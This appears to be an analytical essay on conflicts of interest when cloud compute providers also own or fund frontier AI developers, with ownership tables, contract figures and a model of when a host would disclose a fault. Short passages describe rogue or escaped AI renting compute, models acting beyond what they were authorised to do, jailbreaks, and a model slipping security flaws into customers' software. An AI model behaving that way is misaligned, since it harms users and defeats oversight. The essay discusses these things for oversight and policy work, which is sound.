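# Conflicts of interest when compute providers also build or fund frontier AI models

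## What is the conflict of interest, and why does it matter for defence against dangerous AI?

The most capable AI models run in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies own most of those chips. Several of these companies also build such models or hold shares in the firms that do. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and rents it computing power. Amazon has done the same with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The conflict of interest arises because many plans for containing dangerous AI rely on help from the companies that own the chips, and these companies would lose money if a model they host had to be taken off the market.

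"Compute" means computational resources. A compute provider is a firm that owns or operates data centres that train and run AI models, whether for others or for itself. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. A model's host is the compute provider whose machines run it. One developer can have several hosts. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's.

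Hosting takes two main forms. In a leased cluster, the developer rents machines and runs its own software on them. In a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company runs the developer's model and sells access to it.

### The hope that compute providers will act as defenders

Any dangerous AI system needs chips to run on, whether it has escaped its developer's control or criminals are using it. Large collections of chips are hard to hide and easy to count, and their owner can refuse access. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers own roughly 70% of the world's AI compute. If those companies are responsible, the argument goes, they can find a dangerous system running on their chips and shut off its access to compute.

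*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists practical measures for this. Authorities would need to be able to find the hardware a rogue AI is running on, for instance by tracing its IP address, and shut down the data centre. Cloud companies would check their customers' identities, and perhaps even that a customer is human, so that a rogue AI could not rent more machines. In the optimistic case, the system has spread to only a few data centres, which are easy to find and switch off. The paper warns that tracking might prove "effectively impossible", and that a system spread across personal computers would be much harder to stop than one confined to data centres.

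Another reason for caution is that defenders who use their larger share of compute to run protective AI may still fail in some cases. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives an example: designing and releasing a biological weapon with AI's help may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population, and a big lead in compute does not close that gap.

These difficulties would remain even if no host had a conflict of interest. The conflict adds another, because a host that is able to act may not want to. Outsiders cannot easily make up for a reluctant host. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting runaway AI from publicly available traces, acknowledges that the telling evidence may exist only inside cloud companies' systems. It expects the useful signs to become unusual patterns in how software calls AI models, and unexplained running costs. Cloud providers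 and sellers of model access can see those signs, but they are not the organisations that monitor for AI safety risks.

### What a host can do in principle

A gatekeeper is a private party that can stop another's wrongdoing by withholding a service or an approval. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of compute providers in this role. It proposes that they act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks do between their customers and the authorities that pursue money laundering. Airlines play a similar part in aviation security by checking who their passengers are and refusing to board some of them. The law already gives compute providers a duty of this kind in one field, requiring them to report child sexual abuse material.

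Heim and colleagues divide the role into four capacities: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing means protecting the building, the network and the customer's property, above all the model's weights, which are the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Providers already do much of this with guards, firewalls and barriers between different customers' work. The paper rates these defences as probably sufficient against opportunists, if the customer does its share, but insufficient against persistent, well-funded experts.

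Record keeping takes providers little extra work because they must already track who used which machines, and for how long, to bill customers. If providers keep these records properly, investigators could use them to trace an incident to the customer responsible.

Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to check what a customer tells it. If the rules apply to one very large training run but not to several small ones, a developer might declare several small ones. The provider can compare the declaration with its own measurements of chip use and report any mismatch to the regulator. It can also verify the customer's identity and check whether the machines are training a model or serving one to users.

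Enforcing means restricting the customer's compute by slowing its work, stopping a particular job or closing the account. A government might order this, or the provider might do it under its own terms of service. One of the paper's examples is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Heim and colleagues rated closing an account as highly feasible, but cutting off one particular model as impossible unless the provider looked into the customer's code or data. On a leased cluster, then, the surest way to stop one model may be to cut off its developer, which could be among the host's largest customers. Stopping a model should be easier on a managed model service, since the cloud company runs the model itself and can presumably stop offering it.

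The paper treats reporting to the authorities as a legal question, separate from all four capacities. A provider might keep its records private and hand them over only under a warrant, or a regulator might require notice of every large training run. So when a model goes wrong, three things the host has to do should be considered separately: detect the problem using its records and checks, disclose it to someone outside, and shut the model down or at least restrict it.

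Detecting a problem with a model, acting on it and disclosing it are separate tasks, and a host can do one without the others. It could find a fault, fix it with the developer and tell nobody else. It could also shut down a model whose misconduct it had never noticed, on a tip from the police. Heim and colleagues say that enforcement may rest on such outside intelligence. So a good record of shutting down criminals' accounts is weak evidence that a host would disclose a fault in its best-selling model.

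### What makes it a conflict of interest

Someone has a conflict of interest when other people rely on their judgment and they themselves stand to gain or lose by it. For example, a judge has a conflict if she owns shares in a company that appears in her court. The conflict comes from her position, so it exists before she decides anything and even if she rules fairly. It puts ongoing pressure on her judgment but does not prove misconduct.

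In a 2026 essay for *ProMarket*, Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI partnerships, says Nvidia has a conflict of interest. Nvidia is the dominant maker of AI chips and has invested in some of the developers that need them, so it has a reason to serve those developers ahead of their rivals. Jing adds that no public evidence suggests it has acted on this conflict. Her concern is competition. For safety, the same kind of conflict raises the question of whether a supplier with a financial stake in a model would look for problems in it, report them and act on them.

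A host's private interest is its commercial stake in a model, meaning everything it would lose if the model were withdrawn. This includes any shares in the developer, the revenue from hosting, and the host's own products built on the model. Its duty to the public is less settled. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should have legal obligations towards AI safety, which implies that they largely had none at the time. Where no duty exists, a host that keeps quiet may be breaking no rule, and its commercial interest then conflicts only with a role that other people's plans have assigned to it.

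Those plans tend to treat the host as a second safeguard behind the developer's own precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this approach, defence-in-depth, as multiple layers of *independent* safeguards, so that if one fails the others still hold. A host that profits from the model is less independent than it appears, because if the developer has a financial reason to play down a warning sign, the host may well have the same reason. Both layers can then fail together.

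### Three arrangements between host and developer

How strong the pull is should depend on how host and developer are connected.

In the closest arrangement, the compute provider and the AI developer are the same firm. Google is the main example. According to Epoch AI, it divides its compute between its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers. When Gemini runs on Google's machines, there is no second company to notice a problem, and the same executives are responsible for the model's safety and its sales. Heim and colleagues foresaw a loophole in which a company might claim that it has no "customer" to check because it is supplying only itself, and they insisted that the rules should cover internal use as well.

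In other cases the host owns part of a separate developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The two companies have a contract and separate managements, which can disagree. Owning shares need not give the host control over the developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights whose holders are primarily "strategic business partners". An investor with such shares could not outvote the management over a risky model, but would lose money like any other shareholder if that model failed. The companies also have ties beyond shares. Anthropic calls the large cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

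In the loosest arrangement, the host owns no part of the developer and only rents it computing power. Oracle and CoreWeave come close to this with OpenAI. They still aren't disinterested, because a host with one enormous customer may fear losing it more than a shareholder fears a fall in a small holding. Some hosts are also rivals of their customers. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, rents computing power to Anthropic while building the competing Grok models. Jing worries that such a host gains leverage over its customer, and also that the rental income might make it less keen to compete. Such a host could be tempted to cut off a rival's model too readily, or to leave a lucrative customer alone, so commercial interests do not always favour staying silent.

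A single company can be in more than one of these arrangements. Google develops and hosts Gemini, and it also hosts Claude and owns part of Anthropic, which develops Claude. It therefore makes more sense to assess the conflict of interest for a particular model on a particular host than to sort whole companies into trustworthy and untrustworthy.

### The warning from 2024

Heim and colleagues recognised this problem in their own proposal. They wrote that when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, "there are unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid AI progress. They named Google, OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, and called for extra outside scrutiny in such cases.

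This argument comes from people who wanted compute providers to have a larger role, so it is hard to dismiss as hostility to the idea. But it rests on incentives, and the passage cites no case of a provider and a developer filing a false report together. The word "collude" also doesn't fit every arrangement equally well, because collusion requires at least two parties cooperating in secret. Microsoft and OpenAI could do that, but Google develops Gemini itself and would only have to keep quiet.

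Heim and colleagues mostly had in mind routine reports to a regulator, such as declarations of the size of a training run. The compute provider and the developer would both know the true figure and could agree in advance to hide it. A model that starts doing things nobody authorised is different because neither company planned it, the developer may not know about it yet, and an outside victim may soon find out. The companies could still have an incentive to stay silent, but the 2024 argument does not establish that they do.

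### Misbehaving models and misused ones

A model misbehaves when it acts outside what its developer or operator authorised, and it is misused when it does what someone who means harm asks of it. Misuse often depends on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Anthropic makes much the same distinction for investors, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It lists cyberattacks and weapon design by people who wish to do harm separately from the unintended results of letting AI act with autonomy, for which it cites recent cybersecurity incidents. The two can overlap, as when someone gives a model a harmful task and it goes further than they asked.

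For the host, misuse and a fault in the model itself differ mainly in how much they cost to address. Misuse usually involves a culprit with an account. The host can close that account and keep selling the model to everyone else, and it even gains a reputation for vigilance. If the model itself is at fault, the host may have to withdraw it from every customer, which puts its whole commercial stake at risk. A jailbreak that works for anyone falls between the two, because banning one user does not repair the safeguard.

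The host's incentives also depend on where the misbehaving model is running. An escaped copy might rent machines from another cloud company under a false name. It would have plenty of compute to target, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The company renting to it may have no stake in the model beyond a small bill, and every reason to shut it down. Identity checks are a sensible defence in this case, but they don't stop a model that misbehaves inside its own developer's account, where the customer's identity is genuine, the bills are paid, and the host may own part of the developer.

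## Who hosts, owns and funds whom, and how much is at stake?

The table lists the main ties between hosts and developers as of November 2026. Its last column gives each host's own competing models, because a host that sells a substitute might win back some of its losses if a rival's model left the market.

| Host and developer | Equity | Votes | Computing contracts | Cut of sales | Host's rival models |
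|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 24% | Minority shareholder; OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the board | $250bn of Azure services, promised in October 2025 | Reportedly 20% of OpenAI's revenue, capped, until 2030 | MAI |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7%, or 23.8% if all its notes convert | None | Over $100bn over ten years | Commission on Claude sold through Amazon | Nova |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7% | None | Five gigawatts of Google's chips, with Broadcom | Commission on Claude sold through Google | Gemini |
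| Microsoft and Anthropic | $5bn committed in 2025, plus shares bought in November 2026 | Minority shareholder | $30bn of Azure services | Commission on Claude sold through Microsoft | MAI |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | None reported | None | Use of chips in the Colossus 1 and 2 data centres | None reported | Grok |
| Oracle and OpenAI | None reported | None | Data centres under the Stargate project | None reported | None |
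| Google and Gemini | Full ownership | Full control | Internal | All of it | Not applicable |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting $1 billion into what was then a small research laboratory. In return, Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and its Azure service became the only cloud OpenAI could run on. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the relationship grew tense as OpenAI's need for computing exceeded what Microsoft could supply. OpenAI also made deals with Microsoft's competitors, including Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

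In October 2025, after almost a year of difficult negotiations, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, and dropped its old limit on investors' profits. The original nonprofit received 26% of the business. Microsoft ended up with roughly 27%, then worth $135 billion, and commercial rights to OpenAI's products until 2032, according to AP's *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). Those rights matter for the conflict of interest because Microsoft builds its own Copilot assistants partly on OpenAI's models. If one of those models had to be withdrawn, Microsoft would lose a customer's business and also have to repair its own products.

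The same deal loosened the exclusive arrangement, and an agreement of April 2026 left OpenAI free to work with other cloud companies. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% at the end of March 2026, according to a post on Bubbles about Microsoft's accounts, to 25% by June and 24% by the end of September. The September figure comes from Microsoft's quarterly filing of 28 October, which Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) covers in detail. Microsoft gave no reason for the decline, but it need not have sold any shares, since a shareholder's percentage also falls when a company issues new shares to others.

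The payments may matter more to Microsoft's managers than the shares do. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September, almost 11% of its total revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this is more than the company made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier business.

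An outside analysis of Microsoft's filings estimates that around 70% of the company's AI business depends on OpenAI, according to Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. I would not rely on the exact number, because Microsoft does not separate OpenAI's cloud bills from its revenue-share payments. The order of magnitude is consistent with another disclosure. At the end of 2025, Microsoft's customers had signed contracts for $625 billion of future business, and about 45% of that, or roughly $281 billion, was linked to OpenAI, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*.

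OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. The payments continue until 2030, up to a cap. If the share applies to all of OpenAI's sales, Microsoft profits from ChatGPT even when it runs on Oracle's machines. But if OpenAI is going to reach the cap before 2030 anyway, a few months without a popular model would delay Microsoft's money without reducing it.

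### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023, another $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and has promised up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Google invested $2 billion in 2023 and later committed $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more. Infobae dates that larger commitment to 2024, while Fortune (2026) dates it to April 2026 and reports that the $30 billion depends on milestones. Fortune is probably right because its article was written only two months after the event.

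The early notes have become very valuable. They convert to shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of public trading, so each $1,000 lent at the lower price could become shares worth about $46,500. The right to repayment therefore protects these noteholders much less than it protects an ordinary lender, because a holder who got back $1,000 instead of the shares would lose most of that value.

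On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public, and it amended the filing in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, the amended filing shows Amazon owning 14.7% of the company after the sale and Google owning 13.7%. Anthropic then sold more shares than it had first planned, which probably lowers both percentages slightly. Amazon's holding would rise to 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes into shares.

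Amazon's ownership of Anthropic is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, and Amazon "has elected not to waive" its limit. Amazon's 14.7% holding appears to exceed its cap, so the cap presumably uses a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* puts Amazon's holding at 1.92 billion shares and Anthropic's value at $1,405 billion on the wider count, at $78 a share. On those figures, Amazon would own about 10.7%, which is consistent with the cap.

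The cap limits Amazon's shareholding but limits its exposure much less. The unconverted notes rise and fall in value with the shares, so 23.8% better indicates how much Amazon would lose if Anthropic ran into trouble.

Both companies hold Class N stock in Anthropic, which has the same rights to dividends and other payments as ordinary Class A stock but no votes, except where the law requires them. Class N shares generally become voting shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic's seven founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect the majority of the board.

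Anthropic's share sale went well for the hosts. The company had aimed for $70 to $78 a share and got $83. It and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion worth privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The $2 trillion in that headline is Anthropic's value at the opening price of $111.50. By the close on 19 November the shares had fallen to $97.17, still 17% above the sale price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

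### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within 12 months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter TheZvi, gave an earlier figure of roughly $800 billion, based on the October version of the filing. The later figure is better to use.

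Reports only partly break down the total. Clubic puts Amazon Web Services' share at over $100 billion over ten years, and Storyboard18 puts Microsoft Azure's at $30 billion. Anthropic has described its other agreements in terms of electrical power or access to chips. In a statement published by GIC, Singapore's state investment fund, Anthropic listed up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, five gigawatts of Google's specialised chips through Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's Colossus machines. It also called Amazon its primary cloud provider.

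Some of the hardware Anthropic uses belongs to neither Anthropic nor a hyperscaler. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter, describes a financing company that bought chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The newsletter also reports that Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Lenders and guarantors therefore also lose money if Anthropic cannot pay. A plan that relies on "the chip owner" may depend on a company that was set up to hold debt and has no engineers monitoring the machines.

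These promises also make the hosts depend on Anthropic's growth. The company's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Its commitments amount to about eleven years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic must grow a great deal to pay them on schedule, and a long withdrawal of its best model would put the payments in doubt. Somewhat like a bank with one very large borrower, a host that has built data centres for Anthropic therefore wants the company to stay in business, whatever the host thinks of the shares.

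Hosts also earn money from Claude's customers. A business that uses Claude through its Amazon, Google or Microsoft account pays the cloud company, which keeps a commission and passes the rest to Anthropic. Clubic reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came this way. That is about $14.6 billion of the $33.2 billion total. The hosts keep only a fraction of these sales, so this part of their stake is probably much smaller than their shares or the computing contracts.

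### How a revaluation reaches the host's profits

Shares in a private company have no daily market price. Under American accounting rules, a company that holds such shares can generally leave them at their last known value until similar shares sell at a different price. Suppose a host owns 100 million shares of a developer, recorded at $10 each, and new investors then pay $15 a share. The host now records its shares at $15 and adds the $500 million difference to its profit for the quarter, although it has sold nothing and received no cash. Convertible notes rise in value for the same reason, but the rules can keep their gains out of reported profit until conversion.

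A host can make a large profit from a funding round in which it takes no part. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune. That is more than the $13 billion Amazon has put into the company, including money it invested later that year.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but very little of it reflects the cost of running the business. A News attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of Anthropic's financing agreements, mainly convertible notes. As the company's shares became more valuable, it owed the noteholders more.

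Microsoft uses equity accounting for OpenAI instead. It records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses as they arise, so OpenAI's losses reduce Microsoft's reported profit. But when new investors pay a high price for OpenAI's shares, Microsoft can record a gain even as its percentage falls, because it owns a smaller part of a richer company. The October 2025 restructuring produced such a gain. Microsoft reported that its OpenAI investments reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then added $7.6 billion in the fourth quarter and $207 million in the third quarter of 2026.

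I think such paper gains influence decisions, but less than revenue does, at least while the developer is private. Microsoft leaves them out of the adjusted profit it presents to investors, which suggests that its managers expect the market to disregard them.

Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, its shares have a price every trading day, and holders will generally have to use that price in their accounts. Asianet Newsable calculates that each $1 move in the share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon and $1.8 billion to Google. If the discovery of a dangerous fault in Claude cut the share price to a fifth below its first-day close, Amazon would lose about $37 billion on its shares alone, more than twice its first-quarter gain. Before the listing, such a loss might not have become visible until the next funding round.

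### The stakes beside the hosts' own value

These stakes are huge, but so are the companies that hold them. At the close on 16 November, Amazon was worth $2.79 trillion and Google's parent, Alphabet, $3.49 trillion. At Anthropic's first-day closing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic are worth about $187 billion, or 6.7% of Amazon's market value, and Google's are worth about $174 billion, or 5.0% of Alphabet's. If Amazon could convert all its notes, its holding would be worth about $338 billion, or 12.1% of its market value.

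OpenAI is still private, so Microsoft's stake is harder to value. In October 2025 the stake was valued at $135 billion, about 3.4% of Microsoft's market value of around $4 trillion. In January 2026 OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation between $750 billion and $830 billion, which would make Microsoft's current 24% stake worth $180 billion to $200 billion.

A sceptic could fairly argue that a holding worth 5% or 7% of a company's own value is too small to corrupt it when it has so much else to protect. If Anthropic lost half its value, Amazon would lose about 3% of its own, and technology shares sometimes move that much in a day. Amazon might lose more if it were caught hiding a dangerous fault.

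That argument is sound for the shares, but it leaves out the computing contracts, which are clearly the larger concern for Microsoft. It also assumes that the host makes decisions as a single unit, based on its total exposure. The people who would first hear of a problem probably work in the cloud division, where one developer may account for a much larger part of annual sales than of the whole company's. The managers of Anthropic's account at Amazon could therefore face disaster from a loss that Amazon's shareholders could tolerate.

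### What the competition authorities found

Competition authorities examined these partnerships in 2024 and early 2025, when the sums were far smaller, to see whether the cloud companies might be gaining control over potential rivals. Their findings on influence and access to information are also relevant to safety.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using documents the Commission ordered the companies to produce. The cloud companies obtained equity, rights to a share of revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such partnerships could give the cloud company sensitive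 technical and business information that others lack, and could make it costly for the developer to switch provider. The report describes risks to competition and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

These findings have mixed implications for a safety plan. Access to technical information might help a host notice a fault early, but the high cost of switching ties the two companies closer together and would make a public quarrel between them more expensive.

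Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether each partnership amounted to a merger that it could review. A partnership can qualify if the investor gains "material influence", meaning enough sway over the other company's policy to affect how it competes. This doesn't require majority ownership. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had gained such influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to actual control. In November 2024 it found that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic. It closed its review of Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 because the deal fell below the legal thresholds, one of which was based on Anthropic's UK turnover. Anthropic's revenue is much higher now, so that case might end differently today.

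The finding on Google is the most useful of these for judging whether non-voting stock gives an investor influence over a company. If the authority was right, Google could not steer Anthropic's commercial policy, however much money it had at risk.

### Why a stake without votes still creates an interest

Class N shares carry no votes, but they put as much money at risk as voting shares, and that financial stake is enough to create a conflict of interest. Similarly, under US law, a federal judge must withdraw from a case if she owns any stake in a company that is a party to it, however small and whether or not her shares carry votes.

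Because their shares carry no votes, Amazon and Google cannot use them to make Anthropic keep a faulty model on sale. They might still apply pressure through the computing contracts or any right to be consulted, but the founders and the trust could refuse. A host worried about the model also cannot vote to have it withdrawn.

The host's own management decides whether to examine its records, warn an outsider, or use any contractual right to cut off computing, and nobody at Anthropic votes on these decisions. The host therefore has full control over the choices that would make it a useful defender, and a great deal of money at stake in them. This financial interest doesn't necessarily keep a host silent, since Amazon held its Anthropic notes and shares in June 2026 when it raised an alarm about one of Anthropic's models.

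A shareholder without votes would normally protect itself by selling, but a host with nearly two billion shares would find that difficult because selling so many would push down the price. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also said that the company plans to hold its shares for a long time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. If a host learned of a serious fault before the public did, insider trading law would bar it from selling until the news came out, so it would have to take the loss.

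## In theory, when does a stake delay action and when does it hasten it?

A host that finds a serious fault in a model from a developer it partly owns may lose money whether or not it discloses the fault. If it does, customers leave and the developer's shares fall. If it stays silent and the fault comes to light anyway, the shares probably fall further, and the host has to explain its silence. A shareholding makes both losses bigger, so it could lead the host to stay silent or to disclose the fault sooner.

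### The threshold for acting

Suppose the host owns a share *s* of the developer. If the host immediately reports the fault and takes the model off its machines, the developer's value falls by *A* and the host loses hosting income of *h*. The host's total loss is *sA + h*.

If the host stays silent, the fault comes out later with probability *q*. The developer then loses *B*, which should be more than *A* because the fault has had longer to do damage and people suspect a cover-up. The host also loses *k*, which covers the hosting income it was trying to keep, the damage to its own reputation, and any fines or compensation. Its total loss is *sB + k*. If the fault never comes out, the host loses nothing.

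Acting promptly is therefore cheaper only if

*q* > (*sA + h*) / (*sB + k*)

The right-hand side is the chance of exposure above which a host that cares only about money will speak up. A lower threshold is better for the public.

In an invented example, the losses in billions of dollars are *A* = 50, *B* = 200, *h* = 1 and *k* = 13. A host with no shares loses 1 by acting and 13 if the fault comes out later, so it acts only if it puts the chance of exposure above 1/13, or about 8%. A host with 14.7% of the developer, which is Amazon's holding in Anthropic, loses 7.35 + 1 = 8.35 by acting and 29.4 + 13 = 42.4 on later exposure, so its threshold is about 20%. A full owner loses 51 by acting and 213 on later exposure, so its threshold is about 24%. If all three put the chance of exposure at 15%, only the host with no shares would act.

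Most of the rise in the threshold comes from the first few percent of ownership. A 6.5% holding raises it to 16%, while cutting a holding from 23.8% to 14.7% lowers it only from 21% to 20%. On these numbers, a rule that capped hosts' shareholdings at 15% would lower the threshold very little.

### Why the stake can also work the other way

With no shares, the threshold is *h/k*. As the share grows, the threshold moves towards *A/B*. A stake therefore raises the threshold when *A/B* is greater than *h/k*, and lowers it when *A/B* is smaller. In the example, *A/B* is 25% and *h/k* is about 8%, so the stake delays action.

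If the hosting contract is worth 6 instead of 1, the host's loss on later exposure also rises by 5, from 13 to 18, and *h/k* becomes 33%.

| Share of the developer | Threshold with a small contract (*h* = 1, *k* = 13) | Threshold with a large contract (*h* = 6, *k* = 18) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 33% |
| 14.7% | 20% | 28% |
| 100% | 24% | 26% |

When the contract is large, a compute provider that owns no shares in the AI developer is the most reluctant to act, and owning shares makes it less reluctant. Oracle may be in the first position with OpenAI, with a large contract and no shares.

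Whether a stake delays or hastens action also depends on how investors treat a developer that discloses a problem early. If prompt disclosure took only 10 off the developer's value instead of 50, a 14.7% stake would lower the threshold in the small-contract case from 8% to 6%. Nobody has measured *A* or *B* for a real AI company, so we cannot tell from the theory alone whether Amazon's or Microsoft's shares make those companies slower to act.

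### How likely exposure has to be

Companies have sometimes had good reason to expect less than 20%, though that threshold may look easy to pass. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs a decision by the chemical company DuPont from its internal documents. DuPont made Teflon with PFOA, which its staff knew was toxic and built up in human blood. In 1984 they learned that it had reached local drinking water. Executives could have stopped using PFOA or paid to reduce the pollution, but they carried on and doubled production.

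Shapira and Zingales calculate that silence could have been the profitable choice even if DuPont expected a billion-dollar penalty, as long as it put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%. They doubt that the executives rated the chance any higher, because it took several unlikely events to bring the company to account. The documents don't show what probability the executives had in mind, so the case doesn't establish that this calculation was their motive.

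Delay also helped DuPont, which began paying large penalties 33 years after its 1984 decision. At a discount rate of about 7% a year, a billion dollars paid that much later was equivalent to only $100 million at the time of the decision. Penalties for an AI fault that surfaced within months would hardly be discounted.

The kind of harm probably matters more for AI. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear for its reputation deters a company when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. If a model breaks into one company's computers, that company has a strong reason to investigate. A model that introduces slight security flaws into software for thousands of customers might do more damage overall, yet be much less likely to be traced.

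The host can also lower *q*, the chance of exposure, for instance by keeping fewer records. In the small-contract example, lowering it by one percentage point is worth $130 million to a host with no shares and $424 million to one with 14.7%. A stake always increases this reward for concealment, even where it lowers the threshold for acting. Heavier penalties also increase it, which is why Shapira and Zingales warn that they may encourage companies to suppress information.

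### What the formula leaves out

Harm to outsiders enters the host's calculation only through *k*, as compensation, fines or lost goodwill. If a fault did $100 billion of damage and the law made the host pay $1 billion, the other $99 billion would not affect its choice. The host also counts some losses that are not losses to society as a whole. If Claude left the market, Anthropic's competitors would gain much of what its shareholders lost.

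The calculation also assumes that the host knows what it has found. In practice, it may see odd network traffic and not know whether a model, a customer or a software bug is responsible. If there is only a 50% chance that the fault is real, and a false alarm costs as much as a true one, the host with a 14.7% stake needs a 39% chance of exposure before it acts, instead of 20%. If the chance that the fault is real is below 20%, it stays silent even when a real fault is certain to be exposed. False alarms should actually cost less than true ones, since a model that turns out to be sound can go back on sale. The host can also investigate first, though the model may keep running while it does.

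Such doubts leave room for motivated reasoning, in which people find the convenient explanation more convincing than the evidence warrants. In Smith School of Business' *Auditors Dilemma*, accounting researcher Salterio says he has never met an auditor who wants to be bribed, but has met many who identify with the client's management. Engineers who have worked alongside a developer for years could come to see its models in the same way. Without concealing anything, they might rate a real fault as 30% likely when a stranger would say 60%. For the 14.7% owner, that raises the necessary chance of exposure from 33% to 66%.

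The person who decides also weighs personal gains and losses. Suppose a manager would lose a $200,000 bonus if a model came off the market, and expects $500,000 of damage to her career if it emerges that she kept quiet. She does better by speaking up only if the chance of exposure is above 40%, whatever her employer's threshold is. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of the economics of company liability, notes that rich companies invariably protect their managers from ordinary damages claims through insurance or promises to pay. It also reports an argument that penalties on the company may have little effect on top managers who are acting for their own benefit. Managers may also have left by the time the company is penalized. When the news about PFOA came out, DuPont's decision-makers of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

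Competition can increase what a developer loses by acting. If Claude goes off sale for a month while ChatGPT and Gemini stay available, some customers will never come back, and its developer may also fall behind in research. Both effects increase *A*. A rule that made every developer withdraw models with the same fault would reduce the loss from acting first.

The formula fails most seriously for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year's output of the world economy. The expected damage is $100 billion. Even if such a disaster wiped out Amazon's market value of $2.8 trillion, the company's expected loss would be only about $2.8 billion. Withdrawing the model would cost Amazon $8.35 billion in the example, so on financial grounds alone it would stay silent, even though the expected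 damage is twelve times that cost.

Lawyers know a smaller version of this problem. As Kraakman explains, people who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to be careful, and the usual answer is to make a richer party behind them liable. For an AI developer, that party is the host, which is already among the richest companies in the world. A large enough catastrophe would also endanger the host's executives, which gives them a reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit.

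### What gatekeeper theory requires

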